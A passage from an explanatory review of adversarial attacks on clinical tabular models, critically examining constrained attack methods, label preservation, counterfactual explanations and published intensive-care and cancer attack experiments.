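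CAPGD did better than MOEVA against all five networks here, but MOEVA did better on the botnet data, which has 360 constraints. CAPGD found no adversarial examples in that data, while MOEVA cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 0.0%. RLN still had 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds of MOEVA's evolutionary search, but zero after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer search.

### What fits within a budget of 0.5

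The attacks had an L2 budget of 0.5. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* chose L2 as "suitable for both numerical and categorical features", but its description of the budget doesn't give the size of a category change, and that size affects which changes the attack could make.

With ordinary one-hot encoding, any change of diagnosis has an L2 size of 1.41, nearly three times the budget. Changing ventilation from 0 to 1 has a size of 1, which is also over the budget, so the attack could have changed only numerical columns. If the software instead stored the four diagnoses as codes scaled from 0 to 1, the codes would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Switching from pneumonia to sepsis would have a size of 0.33 and fit within the budget, but switching from sepsis to stroke would not fit.

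When numerical columns are scaled from 0 to 1, an attack within the budget can change one column by half its range, or all 186 by 3.7% of their ranges. To reproduce the results, a tester therefore needs to know how the code scales both kinds of column.

The paper also reports results for other budgets. STG's accuracy under CAA fell from 50.2% with a budget of 1 to 7.8% with a budget of 5. Under one-hot encoding, a budget of 1 allows no change of diagnosis, while a budget of 5 allows up to 12 category switches. The additional errors could come from category switches, larger numerical changes or both. TabNet's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 5.2% between the same two budgets, which suggests the attack searched the larger space less thoroughly.

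### Adversarial training, measured only on deaths

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while a network is learning and trains it to classify them correctly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* applied this to all five networks, using projected gradient descent to make the examples, and then ran CAA on them. These are the results for patients who died:

| Network | Unaltered, standard training | Unaltered, adversarial training | CAA, standard training | CAA, adversarial training |
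|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 77.3% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 78.0% | 60.9% | 66.6% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| STG | 77.6% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 45.2% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 58.4% |

TabNet seems to have gained most, but its jump to 98.4% on unaltered records is suspicious. The comparison covers only patients who died, so a network that predicted death for every patient would score 100%, with or without an attack, despite being wrong about the 91.4% who survived. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how many survivors the intensive-care version of TabNet misclassified. After adversarial training on other datasets, TabNet erred in the opposite direction, detecting 0.0% of bad loans and 0.2% of botnet traffic. This pattern suggests that the training pushed TabNet towards making the same prediction for nearly every record.

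Less extreme shifts in the cut-off also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a network estimates a dying patient's risk of death at 60%. If the cut-off for predicting death is 50%, an attack has to lower that estimate by at least 10 percentage points to change the prediction. If the cut-off is 20%, the attack needs at least 40 points. Lowering the cut-off therefore raises accuracy under attack without making the network's risk estimates any more stable, and it also causes more false alarms.

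### Mining rules from the data

All of these attacks depend on someone writing the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people defined the rules in 14 of the 19 studies with explicit rules. The other five extracted them automatically, and one of those also used manual inspection. Writing rules by hand for a table with 186 columns is slow and requires clinical knowledge.

CaFA, the system that Ben-Tov and colleagues built around TabPGD, extracts rules from the data. They take the form of denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that can't all hold for the same pair of records. A clinical example might be

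not (haemoglobin of x > haemoglobin of x′, and haematocrit of x < haematocrit of x′)

which means that a patient with more haemoglobin than another can't have a lower haematocrit. To check an altered record, the program compares it with real ones. If a real patient has 10.0 g/dL and 30%, an altered record with 10.6 g/dL and 29% breaks the rule. Some genuine patients would break it too, since the amount of haemoglobin in red cells varies. The mining program tolerates violation rates of up to 1%, because a single bad entry could otherwise eliminate a useful rule.

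CaFA then works as follows.

1. Rank the mined rules, and keep the best ones along with a few real records to compare against.
2. Use TabPGD to find an altered record that fools the model and has a permitted value in every column.
3. If the record breaks a mined rule, release some of its columns, starting with those that the rules restrict least. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for new values for the released columns while the rest stay fixed.
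4. Use binary search to find the smallest number of columns to release, up to half of them.

The solver doesn't consult the model, so the new values may undo the error. Releasing few columns makes this less likely.

The quality of the mined rules limits what such an attack can show. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the rules' completeness, which is the share of real records that satisfy all of them, and their soundness. To measure soundness, they broke a known rule in a real record and checked whether the mined rules caught the violation. They compared denial constraints with rules from an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, using data on a bank's marketing calls.

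| Rules | Number of constraints | Real records accepted (completeness) | Violations caught (soundness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the medium set as the best balance. Rules with the same completeness would reject about 10,700 of the 91,713 real intensive-care records. The small set would reject far fewer but let through most impossible records. Even the known rules had exceptions. One, that students are single and no older than 35, held for 99.8% of the bank's customers.

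CaFA is hard to apply to large clinical tables. Its conditions compare the same column in two records and include no arithmetic, so they can't express the formula for mean arterial pressure exactly. The time needed to mine constraints also grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions, and the three datasets used to test CaFA had only 10 to 13 columns. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ruled out CaFA for tests that included the WiDS data because of the number of constraints.

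Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether their altered records could correspond to real web pages. They took 11 real phishing pages and tried to edit each by hand to match its altered record. At best, they produced working pages that evaded the detector in about 55% of cases. Adding the mined rules to the attack worked no better than just changing as few columns as possible, because the rules missed subtle relations between different kinds of links.

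### Do constraints protect a model?

Any adversarial example that satisfies the constraints would also be adversarial without them. Adding constraints therefore cannot lower a model's true robustness, but how much they raise it is disputed.

According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, Sheatsley and colleagues argued that constraints make models substantially more robust. Their attacks on a phishing detector, using rules from Valiant's algorithm, had success rates of at most 60.0%. With the same kind of rules and the same dataset, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack reached 87.6%.

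Their other results help explain the gap. Ordinary projected gradient descent, with no access to the rules, produced valid adversarial examples for only 3.3% of records. With tuned settings and a solver to repair its output, it did so for 67.1%. Valid adversarial examples therefore existed for most records, but nearly everything the unaided attack produced broke the rules. TabPGD reached 77.7% before any repair by the solver, probably because it changes fewer columns by smaller amounts.

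The exact size of the gap is less certain. Sheatsley and colleagues had not published their code, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote their own version of one of the attacks. Their version reached 32.4%, compared with the 60.0% originally reported, so implementation can matter as much as method.

The 87.6% result undermines the claim that these particular rules protect a phishing detector. It is weaker evidence against accurate and complete rules, since Valiant's algorithm caught only 7.9% of deliberate violations in the bank data. Some of the phishing records counted as valid may also have been impossible. The intensive-care results don't settle whether accurate and complete rules protect a model either, because the figures above don't include a matching run of CAA without the rules.

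Constraints can also be added as a defence. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Simonetto and colleagues that adds yes/no columns, each calculated from existing ones. Genuine records automatically satisfy the rules this creates, but an attack designed without knowledge of them will probably break them. The method can help against someone who alters the model's inputs directly, but not against someone who alters a measurement in the chart, because the software then calculates the added columns from the altered value.

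### Attacks on tabular foundation models

The models discussed so far learn from a hospital's own records. Tabular foundation models instead learn in advance from very large numbers of artificial tables. To use one, a hospital supplies some of its own records with known outcomes (the context), and the model predicts a new patient's outcome without further training.

Djilani and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared them with other models on the WiDS data. The attacker knew each model's weights and context but could alter only the new patient's record. Only the evolutionary part of CAA applies to XGBoost and the random forest, which are built from decision trees.

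The last column of the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for unaltered records. It measures how well predictions match actual outcomes across both patients who survived and those who died, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Deaths detected, unaltered | Deaths detected under CAA | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 30.8% | 0.43 |
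| TabICL | 75.5% | 30.5% | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 80.4% | 35.7% | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 49.3% | 11.0% | 0.44 |
| STG | 77.6% | 63.6% | 0.36 |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 5.5% | 0.37 |

The foundation models were less robust than STG but more robust than TabNet or the random forest. The ranking depends heavily on the measure. The random forest detected the fewest deaths but had the highest overall correlation. STG had the lowest correlation, even though it withstood the attack best. Only about 35% of TabPFNv2's death predictions for unaltered records were correct, so an evaluation based on deaths alone leaves out many false alarms.

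An attacker may not know which patients are in the context. Djilani and colleagues simulated this by building adversarial examples on a copy of the model that had only a tenth of the context. On these examples, TabPFNv2 detected 36.9% of deaths, not much more than when the attacker had full knowledge, but TabICL detected 50.4%. When the copy used a different sample of patients from the same training data, TabPFNv2 detected 35.4% and TabICL 40.3%. Keeping the context secret thus gave TabICL some protection and TabPFNv2 much less.

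Some adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model. Records altered to fool TabNet reduced the random forest's detection of deaths from 49.3% to 11.9%, almost as far as a direct attack did, but those altered to fool RLN reduced it only to 46.9%.

Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that replaces records in the context with adversarial versions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Under CAA, this raised detection from 30.8% to 51.5% for TabPFNv2 and from 30.5% to 54.7% for TabICL. When the weights were adjusted instead, detection reached only 31.1% and 32.2%. On unaltered records, the share of TabICL's death predictions that were correct fell from 32.2% to 29.4% with the adversarial context, so part of its gain may come from predicting death more often.

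## When a changed record describes a different patient

The attacks in the previous section succeed when an altered record obeys the rules and the model's output changes. Label preservation, the requirement that the correct answer stays the same, needs a separate check. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 6 of the 53 studies they examined considered it.

People can check whether an altered image still fits its original label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked 40 people to label handwritten digits. For 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the image gave the same answer. They could also judge whether an altered 3 was still a 3. Nobody can look at an altered row of laboratory results and confirm that the patient would still have survived.

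Changing a single pixel has almost no bearing on whether a picture shows a cat. Creatinine, blood pressure and diagnosis are in a clinical table because they are causes or signs of the outcome, so a record with one of them changed can describe a patient with a different chance of dying. An altered record can therefore be valid and plausible without being an adversarial example, because the changed prediction may be correct.

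### Three changes to one record

Suppose the invented patient survived and the model correctly predicted this. Someone then makes one of the changes below, and the model predicts death.

| Change | L2 size after scaling | Is survival still the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine from 1.4 to 1.5 mg/dL | 0.10 | Almost certainly, since two tests of the same patient can differ by this much |
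| Creatinine from 1.4 to 4.0 mg/dL | 2.60 | Perhaps not, since her kidneys would be failing |
| Diagnosis from pneumonia to sepsis | 1.41 | Yes, if both codes describe the same illness |

A robustness test might change a woman's admission diagnosis from pneumonia to sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and pneumonia is a common cause of it. If she has both, hospitals might record her admission under either one. The change then affects only the paperwork, and a model that switches to predicting death has made a mistake. If she has pneumonia without sepsis, the same change describes a sicker woman. The table has only one column for the admission diagnosis, so the record doesn't show which is true.

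A perturbation budget can't separate harmless changes from serious ones here. Recoding her diagnosis changes the record by an L2 distance of 1.41, while doubling her creatinine from 1.4 to 2.8 changes it by 1.40. Any budget that allows the recoding therefore also allows the doubling, which would mean a serious kidney injury.

A distance that fully solved this problem would be hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With an aligned distance, a hospital could compare a new record with one patient who died and one who survived, and predict the outcome of the nearer one. The prediction would always be correct, so the hospital would not need the model under test.

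### A false entry or a sicker patient

When a record is changed, the correct prediction for the real patient may differ from the correct prediction for the patient the record describes. Suppose a clerk enters a woman's creatinine as 4.0 instead of 1.4. Her kidneys are as healthy as before, so a prediction that she will die is wrong about her. But a doctor reading the same chart would also be misled, and a model that avoided the error by disregarding creatinine would miss the danger to patients whose kidneys really are failing. The mistake is a reason for the hospital to check its entries, not evidence that the model interprets records badly.

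This distinction explains much of the disagreement over label preservation. Kireev and colleagues let the correct answer change. They are concerned with whether the attacker succeeds, which is also what matters to a hospital worried about falsified charts. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned medicine correctly has to ask what would happen to a patient who really had the altered values.

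### The same search can produce an explanation

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a woman whose bank has refused her a loan. An explanation might be that she would have got the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be an application that lists two more pets than she has, which changes the decision although nothing about her has changed.

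A program can look for either by minimising

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des)

where d measures how far the new record is from the original, d′ measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one, y_des, and λ balances the two. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that for a linear model, a standard explanation method and two image attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, give identical results under certain settings. With a score f(x), weights w and a decision boundary at zero, all three make the change

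δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose an invented model has weights of 0.8 on scaled creatinine and −0.6 on scaled systolic pressure, and predicts death when the score is above zero. Because the squared weights add up to 1, the smallest change that moves a patient from a score of −0.5 to the boundary is +0.4 in scaled creatinine and −0.3 in scaled systolic pressure. This takes her to 1.8 mg/dL and 112 mmHg. The change is useful as an explanation because the model would have predicted death if her values had been slightly worse than these. It is an adversarial example only if a patient with those values would still survive, which can't be determined from the formula.

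Researchers disagree about how adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent and attribute the difference to what the changed inputs mean. Freiesleben argues that they also differ formally, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified and only counterfactual explanations have to be as close to the original as possible. On either view, testers who attack a model with changed patient records have to judge the correct answer for each record separately before counting a changed prediction as an error.

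### Models that don't react enough

If a model gives the same answer for every small change, it may also give the same answer when the patient has become much sicker. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. They define an invariance adversarial example as an altered input x′ for which

f(x′) = f(x),  the correct answer for x′ differs from that for x,  and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

An ordinary attack looks for a changed prediction with an unchanged correct answer, and this definition reverses both conditions.

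To make such examples, they took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it within the budget. They also edited some images by hand. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

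They then tested a classifier that was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any change within this budget. On the 100 automatic alterations, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to turn one digit into another, so the label it guaranteed could be wrong for the changed image.

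Training against larger budgets made models more prone to this failure. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the test set contains few images like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such models rely on features that predict the label in the dataset without defining it. In that dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well. A mortality model could similarly become robust by relying mainly on age, which many attacks are not allowed to change, and giving little weight to laboratory results.

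The experiments used only handwritten digits, but the same conflict applies to patient tables. Adversarial training with the previous section's budget of 0.5, which can cover half of a column's range, would teach a model to give the same answer at a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL and at 8.9 mg/dL.

### A test with deteriorating patients

Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) point out that a mortality model should warn doctors when a patient is getting worse. Their paper in *Communications Medicine*, *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tests whether such models do.

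Pias and colleagues trained most of their mortality models on MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. Their version had 21,139 stays, 13.2% of which ended in death. The models used 48 hours of measurements to predict death in hospital. To test them, the researchers altered the records of a few survivors with healthy vital signs so that they described serious illness, producing 177,507 test cases. Most cases had one or more vital signs in a critical range, such as a very low temperature. Another 970 varied the score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness.

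They made 12 more cases by starting from a healthy record and following the gradient of one of the models, an LSTM, which is a neural network that reads a series of measurements in order. The channel-wise LSTM in the table below processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

| Model | One vital sign critical: cases detected | Several critical: cases detected | Gradient-made cases detected, of 12 |
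|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 |

Some risk estimates barely changed. When body temperature fell below 34 °C, the channel-wise LSTM estimated the risk of death at between 1% and 8%, below its alarm threshold of 22%. Logistic regression lowered its estimate for every case in which six vital signs were critically high. As an input rises, logistic regression can either raise or lower its estimate but not do both, so it can't represent a vital sign that is dangerous at both extremes. A transformer, a newer kind of network, responded better but still missed critically low breathing rates and critically high temperatures. Adding artificial examples of patients who died to the training data helped little.

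The cancer survival models had similar gaps. In the breast cancer tests, a neural network raised no alarm at any tumour size when nothing else changed. When the researchers set tumour size, affected lymph nodes and tumour grade to severe values together, it raised an alarm for 90% of survivors' records.

The detection rates depend on labels that were not based on observed outcomes. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 mortality cases, and the researchers labelled the rest as deaths because vital signs stayed in ranges considered critical in the medical literature. Many real patients with a critical reading survive, especially if their other measurements are normal. The altered records were also much further from the training data than the ordinary test records, and the vital-sign cases came from only five patients. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The flat responses are stronger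 evidence, because a model's estimate should change when a patient becomes dangerously cold, even if that patient would have lived.

The search for the 12 gradient-made cases started from a survivor's record and changed it in the direction that raised the LSTM's error, much as an attack would. An ordinary robustness test would keep the survivor's label, so it would count a prediction of death as a successful attack. Pias and colleagues counted it as a correct detection, because both doctors agreed that the altered patient was at high risk. The LSTM detected twice as many of these cases as the other two models, probably in part because the search followed its gradient.

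### Ways to judge whether the answer has changed

Some attacks try to preserve the label by keeping each column within the range seen among patients with the same outcome. This does little to preserve the label in intensive care. Pias and colleagues found that individual vital signs had fairly similar distributions in patients who died and patients who survived, so a value seen among survivors can easily belong to someone who is dying.

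Measurement error gives a firmer basis for deciding whether a changed record still describes the same patient. Two readings from the same patient at the same time describe one person with one outcome, so a model shouldn't predict survival from one and death from the other. If repeated creatinine results in a stable patient have a standard deviation of 5%, or 0.07 mg/dL at a level of 1.4, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 0.07 × √2, or about 0.10. In that case, 95% of differences are smaller than 0.19, and the change from 1.4 to 1.5 is well within that limit.

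Changes that are each within measurement error can still be unrealistic together. If an attack pushes ten independent measurements to the edge of their 95% ranges, each in the harmful direction, the chance of errors at least that bad is 0.025¹⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁶. Measurement error can also change the correct answer when the outcome is defined by a threshold. Doctors commonly diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches 1.5 times its usual level. For a patient whose usual level is 1.0 mg/dL, an error that raises a reading from 1.4 to 1.5 is enough to meet that definition.

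Swapping equivalent codes allows larger changes to a record. The International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for pneumonia of unknown cause and for bacterial pneumonia with no named bacterium, and two coders might choose differently for the same chart. Swapping the codes doesn't change the patient's outcome. But the choice of code can be informative, because a doctor is more likely to write "sepsis" for someone who looks very ill. If a model has learned this pattern, raising its risk estimate is partly justified. Testers could partly avoid this problem by using charts that two coders independently coded differently, though this works only for columns that contain codes.

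For larger clinical changes, a tester may know the direction of the effect without knowing the outcome. If rising creatinine always makes survival less likely, a model's estimated risk of death should not fall when creatinine goes from 1.4 to 4.0. Under the same assumption, this rise can't make survival the correct label for a patient who died, so a model that switches from death to survival has made an error. The rise may, however, make death the correct label for a patient who survived. Similarly, lowering a dying patient's creatinine from 4.0 to 1.4 may produce the record of someone who would have lived. The direction of the changes therefore matters a great deal for the intensive-care attacks in the previous section, which all tried to turn predicted deaths into predicted survivals.

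It can be hard to know whether changing a value should raise or lower a model's risk estimate. Blood pressure, glucose and temperature are dangerous at both extremes, so the expected direction depends on the starting value. Low creatinine can come from healthy kidneys or from severe muscle loss, so a lower value does not always mean lower risk. Treatment can obscure the expected direction, because patients whom doctors recognise as high-risk get more care and may die less often as a result. Checking direction also does not test the size of the change, so a model whose estimate jumps from 5% to 95% when creatinine rises by 0.1 would pass.

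Clinicians can consider the whole record, including combinations that no simple rule covers, but Itzhakev and colleagues argue that reviewing each record by hand is neither objective nor scalable. At two minutes a record, one doctor would need about 5,900 hours to review all the mortality cases that Pias and colleagues made. The doctors who estimated the risks in that study also appear to have been among its authors, so their judgements were not independent. Clinicians who don't know which record is the original could compare a small sample of pairs and say whether one patient is clearly sicker, which is easier to judge than whether a patient would die.

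### When the original outcome is uncertain too

Even an unaltered record does not determine whether the patient will die. If 100 patients have identical records and a true risk of death of 30%, about 30 of them will die. A model that predicts survival for all 100 will be wrong about those 30, although nothing in the records could have identified them.

An attack test assigns a real patient's recorded outcome to an altered patient who never existed. Suppose a patient died, and her true risk of death was 55%. An attack makes her record slightly healthier, which lowers the true risk to 45%, and the model's estimate falls by the same amount. With a cut-off of 50%, the prediction changes to survival, and the test counts this as an error because the original patient died. But most patients with the altered record would live, so the model responded correctly.

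For such outcomes, it makes more sense to compare risks. Here r(x) is the true risk among patients with record x, and p(x) is the model's estimate. A tester could call the label preserved if r(x) and r(x′) fall on the same side of the cut-off, or check whether p changed much more than r did. Both methods require knowing r, which the model is supposed to estimate. Few patients match on all 186 columns of a large table, so the tester would need a second model to estimate r, and that model might have the same weaknesses.

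Changes within measurement error largely avoid this problem, because the true risk should be almost the same for the original and changed records. If a model's estimated risk of death rises from 30% to 60% when creatinine goes from 1.4 to 1.5, at least one of the estimates must be wrong by about 15 percentage points or more, whether or not the patient dies.

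## What attacks on clinical records have tested so far

A change to a patient's record that is easy for one person may be impossible for another, so whether an attack on a clinical model is realistic depends on who could alter the record, which values they could change and what they know about the model.

### Who could alter a record

Hospitals have a financial reason to prefer some billing codes over others. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, usually pays more for a stay coded as sepsis than for one coded as pneumonia. If an insurer screens claims with a model, a hospital could learn which of several defensible codes the model accepts. Finlayson and colleagues discussed such incentives in *Science* in 2019. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives two examples based on their work. A model might approve a fraudulent claim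 because it wrongly rates the risk as low, and an altered scan might get past an automated check. Coders usually assign billing codes after the patient has gone home, so their choices can mislead a model that checks claims or learns from past records, but not one that predicts death during the stay.

Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers could change laboratory results as well as codes. *Secure yet fragile*, whose experiments used only medical images, considers hospitals that train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital has a full copy of the model, so an intruder on one machine gains white-box access. *MedAttacker* (2021) argues that black-box access is more realistic for models that predict risk from health records, because companies train them on private data and offer them as cloud services.

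Errors in clinical records are more often accidental than deliberate. A clerk mistypes a value, an analyser drifts, or a nurse enters a reading in the wrong patient's chart. An attack can then simulate the worst plausible error. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends testing clinical models against missing or corrupted inputs, failures of connected services, and malicious use.

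| Source of the change | What can change | Knowledge of the model | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing staff | Diagnosis and procedure codes | Which claims the insurer accepts | The chart has to support the code |
| Patient answering questions | Symptoms, habits, medical history | Usually only the advice it gives | No access to laboratory results |
| Intruder in the hospital's systems | Any column, including derived ones | Possibly the weights | Consistency checks, and staff who know the patient |
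| Accident | Measurements, codes, missing values | None | The usual size and frequency of errors |

People with motive and access could attack a clinical model, but all the attacks described below are researchers' own experiments. None of these studies documents a case in which someone altered a patient's record to fool a model in use.

### Early work on intensive-care records

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that Ballet and colleagues' 2019 study of credit data first drew attention to attacks on tabular models. Sun, Tang and colleagues had already published an attack on a clinical model in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), although that model used hourly measurements instead of a single row per patient. They wanted to find the measurements where an error would matter most, and were not concerned with security.

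They trained an LSTM to predict death in hospital from 37,559 records in MIMIC-III, the intensive-care collection that Pias and colleagues also used. Each record had 19 vital signs and laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attack minimised

max(score of the current answer − score of the other answer, 0) + λ · (sum of all absolute changes)

It worked as follows.

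1. Take a gradient step that moves the model towards the other answer.
2. Shrink every change by λ, and cancel any change smaller than λ.
3. Stop when the prediction flips.
4. Repeat with other values of λ, and keep the altered record with the lowest value of √(m² + 2q²), where m is the largest change and q is the share of values changed.

Sun and colleagues wanted to change few values, because changing many at once could make the record describe a patient with a new disease. However, their formula can favour a record with more changes. A record with a largest change of 0.15 and 3% of its values altered scores 0.156, while one with a largest change of 0.10 and 6% altered scores 0.131. The program would choose the second because its score is lower.

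The attack turned predicted survival into predicted death for more than half of the patients by changing about 3% of the values (27 of 912), none by more than 0.15. Turning predicted death into predicted survival was harder.

The size of a 0.15 change in the original units depends on how the researchers cleaned the data. They replaced values far outside the middle half of each column. If the middle half of creatinine values lay between 0.7 and 1.5 mg/dL, this rule would replace every value above 2.7. If the lowest value were 0.3, the range would be 2.4 mg/dL and a change of 0.15 would equal 0.36 mg/dL, nearly twice the 0.19 that measurement error could explain in the previous section's example. The cleaning would also have removed the high values that indicate severe kidney failure from the data used for both the model and the attack.

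Many of the changes may not correspond to any possible laboratory error. Laboratories often measure creatinine only once or twice a day, so Sun and colleagues filled in most of the hourly values with the average of the patient's other creatinine values. If the laboratory measured creatinine once, at 1.4, the model received 1.4 for all 48 hours. Misreading that test as 1.8 would raise all 48 values, but the attack could raise just one of them. The attack tended to alter the most recent hours. Sun and colleagues state that they did not enforce strict constraints.

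Each measurement's score was the largest change the attack made to any patient's value in a given hour, multiplied by the share of patients whose value it changed, and summed over all hours. Sodium ranked highest when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death, and creatinine when it changed the prediction from death to survival. The score rises with the size of the change, but a measurement is more fragile if a smaller change is enough to flip the prediction. A high rank therefore shows that the attack relied on a measurement, but doesn't show that small errors in it are dangerous.

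Temperature ranked 18th of 19 in one direction and last in the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the scores to decide how often to repeat laboratory tests, with fewer repeats for those to which the model is insensitive. But a model can be insensitive to a measurement because it has failed to learn that the measurement matters. Pias and colleagues later found that dangerously low temperatures barely changed the predictions of a mortality model trained on the same collection.

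In 2019, An and colleagues extended attacks to longitudinal records, which follow patients over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) tested seven attacks on a questionnaire system that chooses which questions to ask, using data from a US health survey. A separate network checked whether the altered answers were medically plausible. The attacks succeeded 33.1% to 64.7% of the time.

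### Laboratory noise without laboratory values

Some recent clinical papers still apply image attacks unchanged, although attacks that follow a table's rules now exist, as in the WiDS intensive-care tests. In *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026) followed 1,006 adults who had been in hospital with COVID-19 in Moscow and used models to predict which of them would have lasting symptoms six months later.

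They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed the condition than to one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and their best type of model, a neural network that represents each patient as a graph, averaged 0.589. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1 lowered this to 0.503, and projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 0.536.

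Krivonosov and colleagues describe the changes as "mimicking plausible laboratory measurement noise", but the model had no laboratory inputs. It used smoking, a list of existing conditions such as hypertension and asthma, and age, which was the only continuous column. The middle half of the patients' ages spanned about 20 years, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 years. The two budgets would therefore allow age to change by about 1.5 and 4.5 years, even though hospitals normally know a patient's date of birth.

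The other columns can only be yes or no. An attack with these budgets could move hypertension from 0 to 0.1 or 0.3, and rounding would return it to 0. Scaling the column first wouldn't help, because a yes/no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations would move it by at most 0.15. Attacks required to produce valid records could have changed only age. A realistic error in this table would be a missed diagnosis, which changes a 1 to a 0, and neither budget is large enough for that.

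The description of the attacks is also unclear about whether they altered the original columns or the graph the software builds from them. A direct change to the graph might not correspond to any change in a patient's record.

Projected gradient descent did less damage than the fast gradient sign method despite having a larger budget, which suggests a problem with the search. Its 20 steps of 0.01 were enough to move each input by 0.2, so it could have reached every record that the fast gradient sign method produced. An effective attack can also push the AUC far below 0.5, by lowering the scores of patients who have the condition and raising the scores of those who don't, so an AUC near 0.5 isn't the lowest possible result.

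The results were also imprecise. For the model trained and tested on women, the AUC fell from 0.582 to 0.466 under the fast gradient sign method. The paper gives a margin of ±0.122 for the lower figure, which is slightly larger than the drop. The abstract reports that all the models were sensitive to the attacks, but the published results cover only the graph network. At most, these results show that a weak model ranks patients differently when its inputs take values that no patient could have.

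### The effect of units in an automated audit

Eniolade's study shows how an attack can run exactly as specified and still give misleading results. AI agents had to write and run code from a written specification for auditing clinical models. Two of the three language models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their runs correctly. A run counted as correct if it matched the reference scores, so the agents' success doesn't show that the attacks suit patient data.

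One set of models predicted death in intensive care from eight columns of MIMIC-IV, a newer version of MIMIC-III: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic and diastolic pressure, temperature, age and sex. The attack moved every column by 0.05 standard deviations. With the standard deviations assumed for the invented patient, this changes systolic pressure by 1 mmHg and age by 0.8 years. If half the patients are women, a sex recorded as 0 becomes 0.025 or −0.025.

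Two of the three models consisted of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the attack took the direction of each change from a logistic regression trained on 30% of the training data. The signs of a logistic regression's gradient depend only on the patient's outcome, so the attack made the same eight changes to the record of every patient who died and the opposite eight to the record of every survivor. Most other attacks described here adapt the changes to the individual record.

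Eniolade scored each model as 1 minus the drop in its AUC, so 1 means the attack had no effect.

| Model for intensive-care deaths | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.324 |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 1.000 |

The random forest's AUC fell by 0.676 according to the printed formula. But according to the accompanying text, a model whose AUC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 scores near zero, which would imply a drop about half that size. Either drop would be remarkable for such small changes. The XGBoost score is ambiguous, as Eniolade acknowledges. The adversarial training may have worked, or the directions taken from the logistic regression may not have mattered to the trees.

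The audit's other dataset, on breast cancer, has the problem with units described in the section on distance. The attack changed each raw value by 0.15. That is larger than the whole range of the cell nuclei's average smoothness (about 0.05 to 0.16) but negligible for their average area (about 144 to 2,501). Logistic regression scored 0.004, which suggests almost total fragility.

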